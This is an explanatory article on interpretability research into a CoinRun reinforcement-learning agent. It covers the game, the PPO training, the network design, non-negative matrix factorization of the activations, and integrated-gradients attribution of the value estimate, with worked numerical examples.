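# Factorizing Activations and Attributing Decisions in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents

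## The CoinRun agent and the question asked of it

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting, occasionally receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting itself to collect more reward. When its input is an image, such as a video game screen, the program is usually built around a convolutional neural network, a type of network designed for images. The network is not given definitions of a coin or an enemy. It develops its own intermediate quantities during training, and its designers cannot tell just by looking at the trained weights whether any of these quantities represents a coin. Interpretability research tries to determine what such quantities represent.

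One approach is to split a network's activations, the numbers its units output for a given image, into a few components using non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Researchers then measure how much each component contributes to the network's final outputs. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent's network takes an image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers across the three colour channels, and outputs ten numbers. One is an estimate of how well the game is going, and the other nine determine the probability of each available action. The researchers wanted to know which objects in the image the network detects, and whether its estimate and its actions depend on them.

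### The game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they did not see in training. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, and chasms with lava at the bottom, all of which kill on contact. There are also boxes that the character can walk past or land on. A level ends when the character dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The coin is the only source of reward, and is worth 10 points according to *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

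A generator builds each level from a seed number. It first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. With 2<sup>32</sup> possible seeds, an agent can meet a new level in every episode. This matters because agents memorize levels when they can. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on a fixed set of 100 levels completed 99% of those levels but only about 67% of new ones. When trained on unlimited levels, the same type of network completed 98% of both training and new levels. The generator varies the layout, but the sets of sprites and movement rules are small and fixed.

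The character is always at the centre of the picture. Hilton and colleagues' agent chooses among nine actions at each step: left, right, up, down, the two upward diagonals, and three that do nothing. Two of the idle actions are redundant, left over from changes to the software for other games. Leaving them out gives the seven distinct actions described in *Instance based Generalization*. Pressing up makes the character jump only after the next action that is not up, and pressing down straight after up cancels the jump. Down also makes the character step off a box.

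A single frame does not show motion, but good play requires knowing the character's velocity. Cobbe and colleagues tried giving the network several recent frames at once, and also tried networks with a memory, but agents learned fastest when the game drew the velocity into the picture as two small squares in the top left corner. The left square shows horizontal velocity, from black (full speed left) to white (full speed right), and the right square shows vertical velocity, from black (falling at full speed) to white (rising at full speed).

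A second version of the game omits these squares. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) made CoinRun one of the 16 games of their Procgen Benchmark and stopped painting the velocity, which they say makes the game significantly harder. All Procgen games share a set of 15 actions. Hilton and colleagues trained their main agent on the original version, whose code Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues have since archived, but some later experiments with the same agent used levels based on the Procgen version.

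In their Procgen work, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on blanked-out images to find out what an agent can achieve without sight. In CoinRun these agents scored 5 out of a possible 10, which means they got the coin in about half of all levels. Moderate success in CoinRun is therefore no evidence that an agent detects anything.

### Policy, value and training

The agent's policy is its rule for acting: a probability for each action, given the current picture. The agent draws its next action at random from these probabilities, so even a good policy occasionally produces a poor move. The value function estimates how much reward lies ahead. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, give the usual definition of the value of a state *x* under a policy π:

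$$V^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward *t* steps from now, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. CoinRun gives at most one reward, for reaching the coin. If that reward counts as 1, the sum is γ<sup>T</sup> when the agent reaches the coin after *T* steps, and zero when it never does. The value is therefore the probability of reaching the coin multiplied by the average of γ<sup>T</sup> over successful attempts.

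Hilton and colleagues used γ = 0.999, following Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, who chose it because an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. Discounting multiplies the value by 0.95 over 50 steps and by 0.61 over 500. OpenAI's announcement of the game, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, says that an episode lasts 100 steps on average, which gives a factor of 0.90. For most of a typical level, the value is therefore a fair approximation to the chance of success, and the approximation improves as the agent nears the coin. But a value of 0.90 could mean that the agent is just short of the coin with a one-in-ten risk of dying, or that it is certain to reach the coin in about 105 steps. A component that raises the value may therefore be related to safety, closeness to the end of the level, or both.

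An agent that has both outputs is an actor-critic: the policy is the actor, and the value function is the critic that supplies a standard for judging its actions. After each step, the training program compares the critic's estimate before the action with the reward received plus the discounted estimate afterwards:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If a badly timed jump lowers the value from 0.95 to 0.60, for example, δ is about −0.35, and training makes that jump less likely in similar situations. Nearly every step in CoinRun brings no reward, so the policy learns mostly from these changes in the critic's estimate.

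The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO adds up the δ values over the following steps, with declining weights, to get an advantage *A* for each action, which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic had estimated. It then adjusts the weights to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

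where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε at 0.2, the objective offers nothing further for making a successful action more than 1.2 times as likely as before, and this prevents a single batch of experience from wrecking the policy. Two further terms penalize the squared error of the value estimate and reward some randomness in the policy.

Those terms all act on the same weights when policy and value share a network. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as the common arrangement for agents that learn from images. What the network learns for one output can help the other, but training the two may push the shared weights in different directions. Sharing is convenient for interpretability because one set of object detectors can serve both outputs, though the outputs may not use them equally.

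Hilton and colleagues trained their agent for around 2 billion time steps, about eight times as long as the agents in the original CoinRun experiments. They also doubled both the number of parallel workers and the number of game copies per worker, which on the standard settings raises the total from 256 copies to 1,024. The larger batches seemed necessary for their smaller network to reach the usual performance.

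### The network

A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. In the first layer each filter covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so it consists of 147 weights and a constant. At every position the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. For filter *k* at position (*i*, *j*), the activation is

$$a_{i,j,k} = \max\Big(0,\ b_k + \sum_{u,v,m} W_{u,v,m,k}\; x_{i+u,\,j+v,\,m}\Big)$$

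where *x* is the layer's input, *u* and *v* run over the filter's height and width, and *m* runs over the input's colours or channels. A channel is the full map of activations that one filter produces. The second convolutional layer treats the channels of the first as its input in the way that the first treats colours, and so on through the network. Because of the maximum in the formula no activation is negative, which is what permits a non-negative factorization.

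Between some of the layers, a pooling step replaces each block of 2 by 2 neighbouring activations in a channel with the square root of the sum of their squares (L2 pooling). This halves the resolution, so each later activation depends on a larger part of the picture. The last column of the table follows from the filter and pooling sizes, for filters that move one position at a time.

| Layer | Operation | Channels or units | Width of picture behind one activation |
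|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 7×7 convolution | 16 | 7 pixels |
| 2a | pooling, then 5×5 convolution | 32 | 16 pixels |
| 2b | 5×5 convolution | 32 | 24 pixels |
| 3a | pooling, then 5×5 convolution | 32 | 42 pixels |
| 4a | pooling, then 5×5 convolution | 32 | 78 pixels (wider than the picture) |
| Dense | pooling, then dense layer | 256 | whole picture |
| Dense | dense layer | 512 | whole picture |
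| Output | dense layer | 10 | whole picture |

In a dense layer, every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The value function and the policy share all layers up to and including the 512-unit layer. After that, one output unit gives the value, and nine give scores that the program converts into action probabilities. The network has no memory and processes each frame separately. Hilton and colleagues chose this design so that they could explain a decision without displaying several frames at once.

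"Factorizing Activations and Attributing Decisions in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents" finds components for coins, buzzsaws and enemies in layer 2b, the third of the five convolutional layers. At each position, this layer outputs 32 numbers, one per channel, and a component is a weighted combination of these channels. Each activation in layer 2b depends on a square 24 pixels wide, a little over a third of the picture's width. In layer 4a, the corresponding square is larger than the whole picture, so a single activation can mix information about many objects.

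These components are cleanly located partly because of how the network was designed. Hilton and colleagues started from the image-processing network in IMPALA, Espeholt and colleagues' system for training agents on many machines at once, and changed it in ways they hoped would make it easier to interpret without noticeably reducing performance. They removed the residual connections, which let information skip layers, so that everything passes through every layer. They matched the size of the pooling blocks to the distance between them, because overlapping blocks leave a grid pattern in the gradients (the gradient of an output is its rate of change with respect to each activation). They replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each block, with L2 pooling because L2 pooling gives smoother gradients. They also moved capacity from convolutional to dense layers to leave more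 room for non-visual processing.

Cutting the convolutional layers from 12 to 5 seemed to make the most difference. (Espeholt and colleagues count 15 in their large network, so the two papers disagree on the starting number.) With 12 layers, the components that identified objects were spread over several layers and mixed with others that were harder to interpret, whereas with 5 they were concentrated in layer 2b. The agent is therefore a favourable case for the method, and success with it is weaker evidence about networks that haven't been simplified to make them easier to interpret.

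### Response, contribution and removal

Suppose a component in layer 2b becomes active wherever a buzzsaw is on the screen. The conclusion that the agent uses this component to avoid buzzsaws combines several claims that need different evidence.

The most basic claim is that the component's activity correlates with the presence of buzzsaws. Looking at many frames can establish this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of such evidence with language models that refuse some requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, the layer contains information about refusal, but something else may cause both the activations and the refusal. Similarly, every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so a component that responds to the wall will also tend to be active when there is a coin.

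Attribution divides one of the network's outputs, for one picture, among the activations of an earlier layer, using the gradients of that output. Hilton and colleagues used a version called integrated gradients. With it, researchers can find that a component responds strongly to some object but contributes almost nothing to the value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes this division of a single prediction from the effect of an intervention, and warns that confusing the two is a major source of misinterpretation. The danger is somewhat smaller inside a network, because researchers have the complete function from layer 2b to the value and can compute its gradients directly, but the two quantities can still differ. For example, two channels with activations *a* and *b* might both respond to buzzsaws, and the network might lower its value estimate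 by min(1, *a* + *b*). If both activations equal 1, the estimate drops by 1, and an even-handed attribution assigns half of the drop to each channel. But setting *a* to zero would not change the estimate, because *b* alone is enough to lower it by 1.

Testing what happens when a component is gone requires an intervention. Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received the component, then counted the agent's deaths by cause. According to Joshi and colleagues, such evidence supports a claim about the effect of that change under the conditions tested. It does not prove that the component is the only mechanism, or that the effect will be the same in unfamiliar situations.

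Interventions can also mislead. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) defends correlational work by comparing it to genetics, where correlational studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance, whereas editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes. Channels in a network can also have several uses. If an agent starts to die on buzzsaws after an edit, the edit may have removed its buzzsaw detector or damaged its ability to jump. To tell which happened, researchers have to check how the edited agent handles enemies and other hazards too.

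## Splitting activations into components and labelling them

A single CoinRun frame produces thousands of activations in layer 2b, too many to examine one by one. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem with GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They lost the locations when they looked at whole channels, and they couldn't separate the different things the network had detected at one spot when they looked at whole positions. Because many channels and positions tend to be active together, and others are hardly active at all, they used NMF to gather the activations into a few groups.

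Olah and colleagues computed new groups for each photograph and warned that groups from one would not work well on another. Hilton and colleagues looked for components that would apply throughout the game. This is a more reasonable hope for CoinRun than for photographs because the same few sprites appear in every level.

### From frames to components

The researchers let the agent play and sampled a few thousand frames at widely spaced moments to avoid long runs of nearly identical images. They passed each frame through the network and recorded the 32 channels of layer 2b. Only one pooling step comes before this layer. So if the convolutions preserve the width of their input, as is common, each channel is a 32 by 32 grid and one frame yields 32,768 activations.

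The next step flattens all of this into a single matrix *A*. Every position in every frame becomes a row, and every channel becomes a column. On a 32 by 32 grid, 3,000 frames give about three million rows. NMF then approximates *A* by the product of two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

$$A \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\quad H \ge 0$$

If the activation matrix has *n* rows and is factorized into *k* components, *W* is *n* × *k* and *H* is *k* × 32. Each row of *H* is a component, a pattern across the channels given by 32 weights. Each row of *W* gives the strength of every component at one position in one frame. Reshaping a column of *W* to match the frames produces a map of where the corresponding component is active.

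The factorization ignores position, so a row for the top right of the screen counts the same as a row for the bottom. This suits a convolutional layer, where a coin produces much the same 32 numbers wherever it appears. Flattening treats all these appearances as examples of one pattern. Ignoring position works less well for anything whose meaning depends on where it is, such as the velocity squares in the top left corner of CoinRun's screen.

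A small case with three positions, three channels and two components shows what the two matrices contain:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0&4\\0&3&1\\1&3&3\end{pmatrix}}_{A}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{W}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&3&1\end{pmatrix}}_{H}$$

The components are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1). The top row of *A* contains only the first component, with strength 2, which gives (2, 0, 4). The middle row contains only the second, with strength 1. The bottom row contains both, each with strength 1, which gives (1, 0, 2) + (0, 3, 1) = (1, 3, 3). If the first component were the pattern for a coin and the second the pattern for a wall, the bottom row could represent a position with a coin beside a wall. The third channel is active in all three rows, so on its own it would not distinguish coins from walls. The factorization splits its activity of 3 in the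 bottom row into 2 for the coin and 1 for the wall.

### Why the numbers must not be negative

Layer 2b consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose outputs are never negative, so NMF can be applied to them. The main reason for using NMF is that its components can only be added together, not subtracted. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, contrast it with principal component analysis, which allows negative numbers and therefore combines patterns that partly cancel. Describing a patch as "two of this pattern minus one of that" may be accurate, but it is hard to read as a list of objects.

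In *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Gillis (2014) shows that NMF with 49 components splits 2,429 small photographs of faces into parts such as eyes, noses, moustaches and lips. The parts are localized because both matrices tend to contain many zeros. At a solution, each entry is either zero or at a point where a tiny change would make no difference to the error. Entries that would have gone negative without the nonnegativity constraint usually stop at zero.

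For GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues accepted a less accurate approximation to get groups that seemed more independent and more meaningful. They report this from experience, without measuring it. The assumption that activations are sums of parts can also be wrong. If an enemy standing on a platform lowers the activity of a channel that platforms raise, no component can represent the lowering. The factorization then either represents the scene as a different sum or leaves an error.

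### Finding the two matrices

The usual objective is to make the squared error as small as possible:

$$\min_{W\ge 0,\; H\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\big(A_{ij}-(WH)_{ij}\big)^2$$

Finding the best *W* for a fixed *H* is a convex problem, so it has no false minima, and the same is true of finding *H* for a fixed *W*. Most programs therefore improve the two matrices in turn. Convexity also makes it easy to apply the components to a new frame, by keeping *H* fixed and solving for the new rows of *W*.

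The standard update rule, from Lee and Seung, multiplies each entry by a ratio. With *i* for the row of *A*, *j* for the channel and *c* for the component, it is

$$H_{cj}\leftarrow H_{cj}\,\frac{(W^{\top}A)_{cj}}{(W^{\top}WH)_{cj}},\qquad W_{ic}\leftarrow W_{ic}\,\frac{(AH^{\top})_{ic}}{(WHH^{\top})_{ic}}$$

The ratio is above 1 when raising the entry would reduce the error, below 1 when lowering it would, and 1 when *WH* equals *A*. Every factor is non-negative, so the result is too. Suppose in the small example *H* is correct but the top row of *W* is (1, 0) instead of (2, 0). For the wrong entry, the numerator is 2·1 + 0·0 + 4·2 = 10 and the denominator is 1·1 + 0·0 + 2·2 = 5. Multiplying the entry by their ratio, 2, corrects it in one step, though the program generally needs many steps.

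Lee and Seung prove that no update can increase the error. At each step they construct a simpler curve that touches the error at the current estimate and lies above it everywhere else, and the update moves to the curve's lowest point. The error there is at most the height of the curve, which is at most the previous error.

This does not guarantee the best factorization. The problem is not convex in *W* and *H* together, and Gillis notes that it is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. He also corrects Lee and Seung's claim that their updates always converge to a local optimum. Because the updates multiply each entry, an entry that reaches zero stays at zero even if raising it would reduce the error. Programs can avoid this by resetting such entries to a small positive number.

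### When one matrix has several factorizations

Even an exact factorization is not unique. Doubling a row of *H* and halving the matching column of *W* leaves the product unchanged, so the strengths of two components are comparable only after their rows of *H* are put on a common scale. The order of the components is also arbitrary. Neither ambiguity matters much in practice, but some matrices can also be factorized into different sets of components.

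Any invertible matrix *Q* for which *WQ* and *Q*<sup>−1</sup>*H* contain no negative entries gives another factorization, because (*WQ*)(*Q*<sup>−1</sup>*H*) = *WH*. Suppose that the coin pattern (1, 0, 2) and the wall pattern (0, 3, 1) from the example never occur alone, and that the three positions contain them in the proportions 2:1, 1:1 and 1:2. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&3&5\\1&3&3\\1&6&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&3&5\\1&6&4\end{pmatrix}$$

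Both products reproduce the activations exactly, so the activations give no reason to prefer separate coin and wall components over two mixtures of coin and wall. The original example includes a position with only a coin and another with only a wall, so the same change there would put −2/3 into *W*, which the constraint forbids.

*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* gives a general condition that rules out such alternatives.

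 This 2018 article shows that when both matrices are "sufficiently scattered", every optimal solution is the same apart from scale and order. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) spells out the main requirement. For *W*, it is that non-negative combinations of the rows must cover every non-negative vector *x* of *k* strengths that satisfies

$$x_1+\dots+x_k \ \ge\ \sqrt{k-1}\;\sqrt{x_1^2+\dots+x_k^2}$$

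and the columns of *H* must do the same. With two components, every non-negative vector satisfies the inequality, so the sample must contain each component on its own. With more components, pure examples are no longer necessary, but the sample still needs positions where various components are absent.

*A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2016) reviews a simpler warning sign. If one component is active only at positions where another is also active, the factorization cannot be unique. For example, if a coin component is active only where a wall component is, one could lower the wall component's strength slightly at those positions and make up the difference by adding some of the wall's pattern to the coin component. The fit would be equally good, but the "coin" component would now be partly a wall component. This is a realistic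 concern in a game where every level ends with both a coin and a wall.

These results concern exact factorizations, but the factorization of layer 2b is approximate. Pan and Doshi-Velez add that it is generally hard to tell whether a given dataset meets the conditions for uniqueness. Practitioners often rerun the program from random starting points to see whether they get the same components.

### How many components

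Choosing the number of components is "usually rather tricky", according to Gillis. People try several numbers and keep the most useful one, look at how quickly the singular values of the matrix decline (roughly, how much each further dimension adds), or rely on knowledge of the subject. If there are too few components, different objects have to share one, and if there are too many, a single object may be spread over several.

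Hilton and colleagues labelled 16 components for layer 2b, which has 32 channels. Most of these components were close to one-hot, meaning that nearly all the weight in a component's row of *H* falls on one channel. NMF therefore mostly picked out individual channels, with less blending than the worked example might suggest.

A matrix can have more than one exact factorization, so a one-hot result alone does not show that the components are the right ones. An example from Gillis, transposed to match the layout used here, has the rows (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). One exact factorization uses each channel as a component. Another uses the first three rows as components and writes the last row as the sum of half of each.

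### Generated images fail

Labelling a component requires finding out what activates it. For GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues used feature visualization, which generates a picture that raises a chosen activation. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Olah and colleagues preferred generated pictures to collected photographs because they guard against spurious correlation. A generated picture contains only what the optimization put there, while a photograph that activates a dog-ear detector also contains grass and a collar, which could be mistaken for what the detector responds to.

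Gradient-based visualization produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer of the CoinRun network except the first, which computes simple convolutions of the picture. The first layer's results resembled those from an image classifier. The method had already struggled with agents trained on Atari games, and Hilton and colleagues tried many variations to get it to work on the CoinRun network.

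One common remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the picture at random during the optimization, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. They tried both larger and smaller shifts. Rotation and rescaling made less sense for CoinRun, where objects always appear upright and at a fixed size. They noticed that the clouds tended towards extreme colours such as pure red or black, so they added a penalty on the activations of the first layer. This shrank the extreme region but did not otherwise help.

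Maximizing NMF components instead of single channels did not help either, nor did using a "caricature" objective, which scores a picture higher the more its activations match and exaggerate those of a reference picture.

They then retrained the agent with more varied visuals. They used randomly generated sprites, added noise to the images (independently for each pixel in some runs, spatially correlated in others), and briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to mislead it. Nothing they tried noticeably improved the pictures.

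Hilton and colleagues' explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual ability. An agent can recognize a coin or a buzzsaw from an arrangement of a few coloured pixels. Such a shortcut works on game frames, which all look alike, but the optimization searches among all possible images, where the shortcut may respond to almost anything. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Random sprites should have made fixed colour patterns less useful, but they did not help. The researchers answer that simple shortcuts were still enough to solve the modified game, and concede that their conjecture linking varied training to interpretable features may need refining.

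### Labels from real frames

They used dataset examples instead. For each component, a program finds the positions in the sampled frames where the component is strongest and displays the patch of the frame around each. It limits the number of examples from any one position to avoid filling the display with near-copies. A person then labels the component from these patches. Searching only real frames avoids the clouds of colour but loses the protection against spurious correlations, such as the one between the coin and the wall at the end of a level.

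The 16 labels for layer 2b fall into the following groups.

| Subject | Labels |
|---|---|
| Coins and hazards | Coin; buzzsaw obstacle |
| Terrain | Long left-facing wall; short left-facing wall; step; left end of platform (two components); right end of platform (two components); left edge of box; top left corner of box |
| Edge of the picture | Top/right edge of screen |
| Two alternatives | Buzzsaw obstacle or platform; agent or enemy moving right; velocity info or left edge of screen; left end of platform or bottom/right of screen (with a question mark) |

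Most of the components correspond to terrain. Only two are unambiguously labelled as something that ends a level. No label includes enemies moving left, although a component for these emerged when the researchers factored attributions instead of activations. Four labels list two alternatives each. Such a component may respond to a visual feature that both things share, or the network may use one channel for unrelated purposes. Olah and colleagues found units of the second kind in GoogLeNet, including some that responded to both cats and cars.

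The repeated labels are ambiguous in a different way. Two components for the left end of a platform could mean that 16 components were too many and the factorization split one detector in two, or that the two differ in a way the label does not capture. GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears that appear to vary in droopiness, length and surroundings, and Olah and colleagues warn that a verbal label loses such differences.

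Some ambiguities come from ignoring position, so Hilton and colleagues made a second kind of display to find them. For each position on the grid, the program picks the frame in which the component is strongest at that position, with a limit on how often it can reuse a frame. It arranges the patches from these frames like a game screen and makes a patch transparent where the response is weak.

For the coin component, the left half of this display is mostly transparent because coins never appear there. But the top left corner shows white squares, because the component also responds strongly to the horizontal velocity square when the agent is running right at full speed. Later layers can separate the two uses because they receive the activations together with their positions. Adding up the component's strength over the whole frame discards those positions, so a researcher who did this would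 count a fast run as evidence of a coin. Removing the component from the network would also remove some information about speed along with the information about coins.

### Strong examples and ordinary ones

Dataset examples are the cases where a component is most active, so they may not be typical, as Hilton later pointed out in a comment on other researchers' experiments with the agent. For example, coins may appear in most of a component's examples even if the component gives them only a small weight. He suspected something similar had happened with the component labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". All of its dataset examples contain buzzsaws, but during play it is often active for platforms without them.

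The distortion can be large. Suppose that a component has strength 1.0 at any platform and 1.2 when there is also a buzzsaw, and that one platform patch in 20 has a buzzsaw. Among 10,000 platform patches, the 500 with buzzsaws rank highest, so every example on display contains one. Someone who saw only those examples would probably label the component a buzzsaw detector, even though buzzsaws add only 100 to its total activity of 10,100, or about 1%.

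A component labelled "buzzsaw obstacle" may also be inactive for many buzzsaws, such as those partly hidden behind an enemy, even if its strongest examples all contain one. A better check would sample patches from the whole range of activation strengths, including zero, and count how often the component is active with and without a buzzsaw. CoinRun suits this check because the game program has the location of every object it draws, so it could automatically identify which patches contain a buzzsaw.

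## Attributing value and actions to the components

The labels describe what activates each component, but not what it contributes to the value estimate. To measure that, Hilton and colleagues split the network into two functions. *A* turns the picture *x* into the activations of layer 2b, and *F* turns those activations into the value:

$$V(x) = F(A(x))$$

The problem is then to divide the output of *F* among the activations, and to summarize the result with a few components.

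### Gradient times activation

If *F* were linear, this would be easy. Each activation would add its own strength multiplied by a fixed weight. For a nonlinear *F*, the obvious substitute for the weight is the gradient, which gives activation *i* the attribution

$$a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(a), \qquad a = A(x)$$

However, the gradient describes only how the output changes near the actual activations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the whole output of 1 is due to *x*, but the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit. Likewise, if a coin component stopped raising the value beyond a certain strength, a plainly visible coin would appear to contribute nothing.

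The method can also give too much credit. Take two activations and the function

$$F(a_1,a_2) = a_1a_2 + 2a_1$$

It equals 4 at (1, 2). The gradient there is (*a*<sub>2</sub> + 2, *a*<sub>1</sub>) = (4, 1), so gradient times activation gives 4 and 2, which sum to 6. The sum is 2 too high because both activations get full credit for the product *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>, which equals 2 and is therefore counted twice.

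### Integrated gradients on a hidden layer

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the end point with its average along a path from a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues developed the method to attribute predictions to a network's inputs, and Hilton and colleagues applied it to a hidden layer, layer 2b. Their path runs in a straight line from a baseline where all of the layer's activations are zero to the actual activations, so at a fraction α of the way, every activation is α times its actual value.

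The formula follows from asking how the output changes along this line. Let *g*(α) = *F*(α*a*). By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)$$

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives

$$F(a) - F(0) = \sum_i\ \underbrace{a_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha}_{\text{attribution to activation } i}$$

The left side is *V*(*x*) − *F*(0), so the attributions add up to the difference between the network's value estimate and its estimate at the baseline, a property called completeness. The derivation requires *F* to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks built from ReLUs and pooling meet these conditions.

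In the example, the path runs through the points (α, 2α), where the gradient is (2α + 2, α). Its average over the path is (3, ½). Multiplying this average by the activations gives 3 for the first and 1 for the second, which sum to 4, as they should. Each activation now gets half the credit for their product.

For a convolutional layer, the result is one number for every position and channel. Hilton and colleagues describe positive numbers as "good news" and negative ones as "bad news". Suppose *F*(0) is 0.90 and the value for some frame is 0.94. The attributions might then be +0.06 for a coin, −0.03 for a buzzsaw and +0.01 for everything else. The coin is good news because it raises the network's estimate of how likely the agent is to reach the end. Anything the network mistakes for a coin will raise the value too.

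Computing the exact integral is impractical, so programs average the gradient at points along the path. Hilton and colleagues used ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. These average 0.55 instead of 0.5 because they include the end of the path but not the start. In the example, this gives 3.1 and 1.1, for a total of 4.2, which is 5% too high. With *m* steps the total is 4 + 2/*m*, so 50 steps would reduce the error to 1%. Using the midpoints of the ten intervals would remove the error in this case, though not for every function.

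Ten steps is fewer than usual. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. *Layer Attribution*, part of the documentation for the Captum software library, gives a default of 50 steps and an option to return the discrepancy in the sum. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum against *V*(*x*) − *F*(0), which takes little computation. Hilton and colleagues do not report this discrepancy for the CoinRun agent, so small attributions in their results deserve some caution.

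### Factorizing attributions instead of activations

Attributions can also be used to find components. Hilton and colleagues found that NMF worked better on value attributions than on activations. They computed the attributions for a similar sample of frames and flattened them into a matrix *T*, laid out like the activation matrix.

NMF cannot handle the negative entries of *T*. The researchers therefore put the positive entries in one matrix and the sizes of the negative entries in another, with zeros elsewhere, and stacked the two:

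$$T = T^{+} - T^{-}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}T^{+}\\ T^{-}\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}W^{+}\\ W^{-}\end{pmatrix}H$$

For instance, a row (2, −1) becomes (2, 0) in the upper half and (0, 1) in the lower half. Both halves use the same components, the rows of *H*, so a single buzzsaw component can have positive attribution at one position and negative at another. Subtracting the lower half from the upper gives *T* ≈ (*W*<sup>+</sup> − *W*<sup>−</sup>)*H*.

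Hilton and colleagues mention that they could have placed the positive and negative parts of the attributions side by side instead. Each component would then have 64 weights, and could combine positive attribution in one channel with negative attribution in another. But the positive and negative attributions of a buzzsaw channel would occupy separate columns, and might end up in separate components.

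NMF minimizes squared error, so its components mainly fit the largest entries in the matrix. Suppose a wall channel has activation 5 at 100 positions, and each unit of activation changes the value by 0.0001 on average along the path. A buzzsaw channel has activation 1 at two other positions, and each unit lowers the value by 0.03. In the activation matrix, the squared entries total 2,500 for the wall and 2 for the buzzsaw, so a single component would fit the wall. In the attribution matrix, they total 0.000025 for the wall and 0.0018 for the buzzsaw, which is 72 times as large, so the component would fit the buzzsaw instead.

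This matters most when there are few components. For one frame, Hilton and colleagues show the value attribution reduced to four:

- buzzsaw obstacle
- coin
- enemy moving left
- agent or enemy moving right

The first four of the 16 activation-based components are a short left-facing wall, velocity information or the left edge of the screen, a long left-facing wall, and the left end of a platform. The attribution-based components clearly have more to do with whether the agent survives. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the order of NMF components is arbitrary and the first four of 16 need not be the four that a smaller factorization would find. Factorizing the activations into four components would be a better test.

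In the same frame, which Hilton and colleagues chose by hand, the ten largest combinations of position and component account for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. There are 4,096 such combinations on a 32 by 32 grid. They suggest that attribution is so concentrated because the network recognizes objects from a few pixels.

Like the activation-based components, the attribution-based ones are close to one-hot. Hilton and colleagues do not explain why. The concentration of attribution probably contributes. If only one channel matters at most positions, the matrix contains many nearly pure examples of single channels, and mixing channels in a component would increase the error. The split by sign may also help, because it puts channels with opposite effects at the same position into different rows. This near-one-hot structure makes the components easier to use, since attribution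 to the buzzsaw component is approximately attribution to one channel, and the choice of factorization matters less than it would for a dense mixture of channels.

### The residual

Four components cannot reproduce every pattern across 32 channels. The residual is the part of the attribution that the components miss:

$$R = T - (W^{+}-W^{-})H$$

If the components were exactly one-hot, the residual would consist of the attributions to the 28 channels that no component selects. For example, if a position had attributions (2, −1, 0.5) to three channels and the components selected the first two, the residual would be (0, 0, 0.5).

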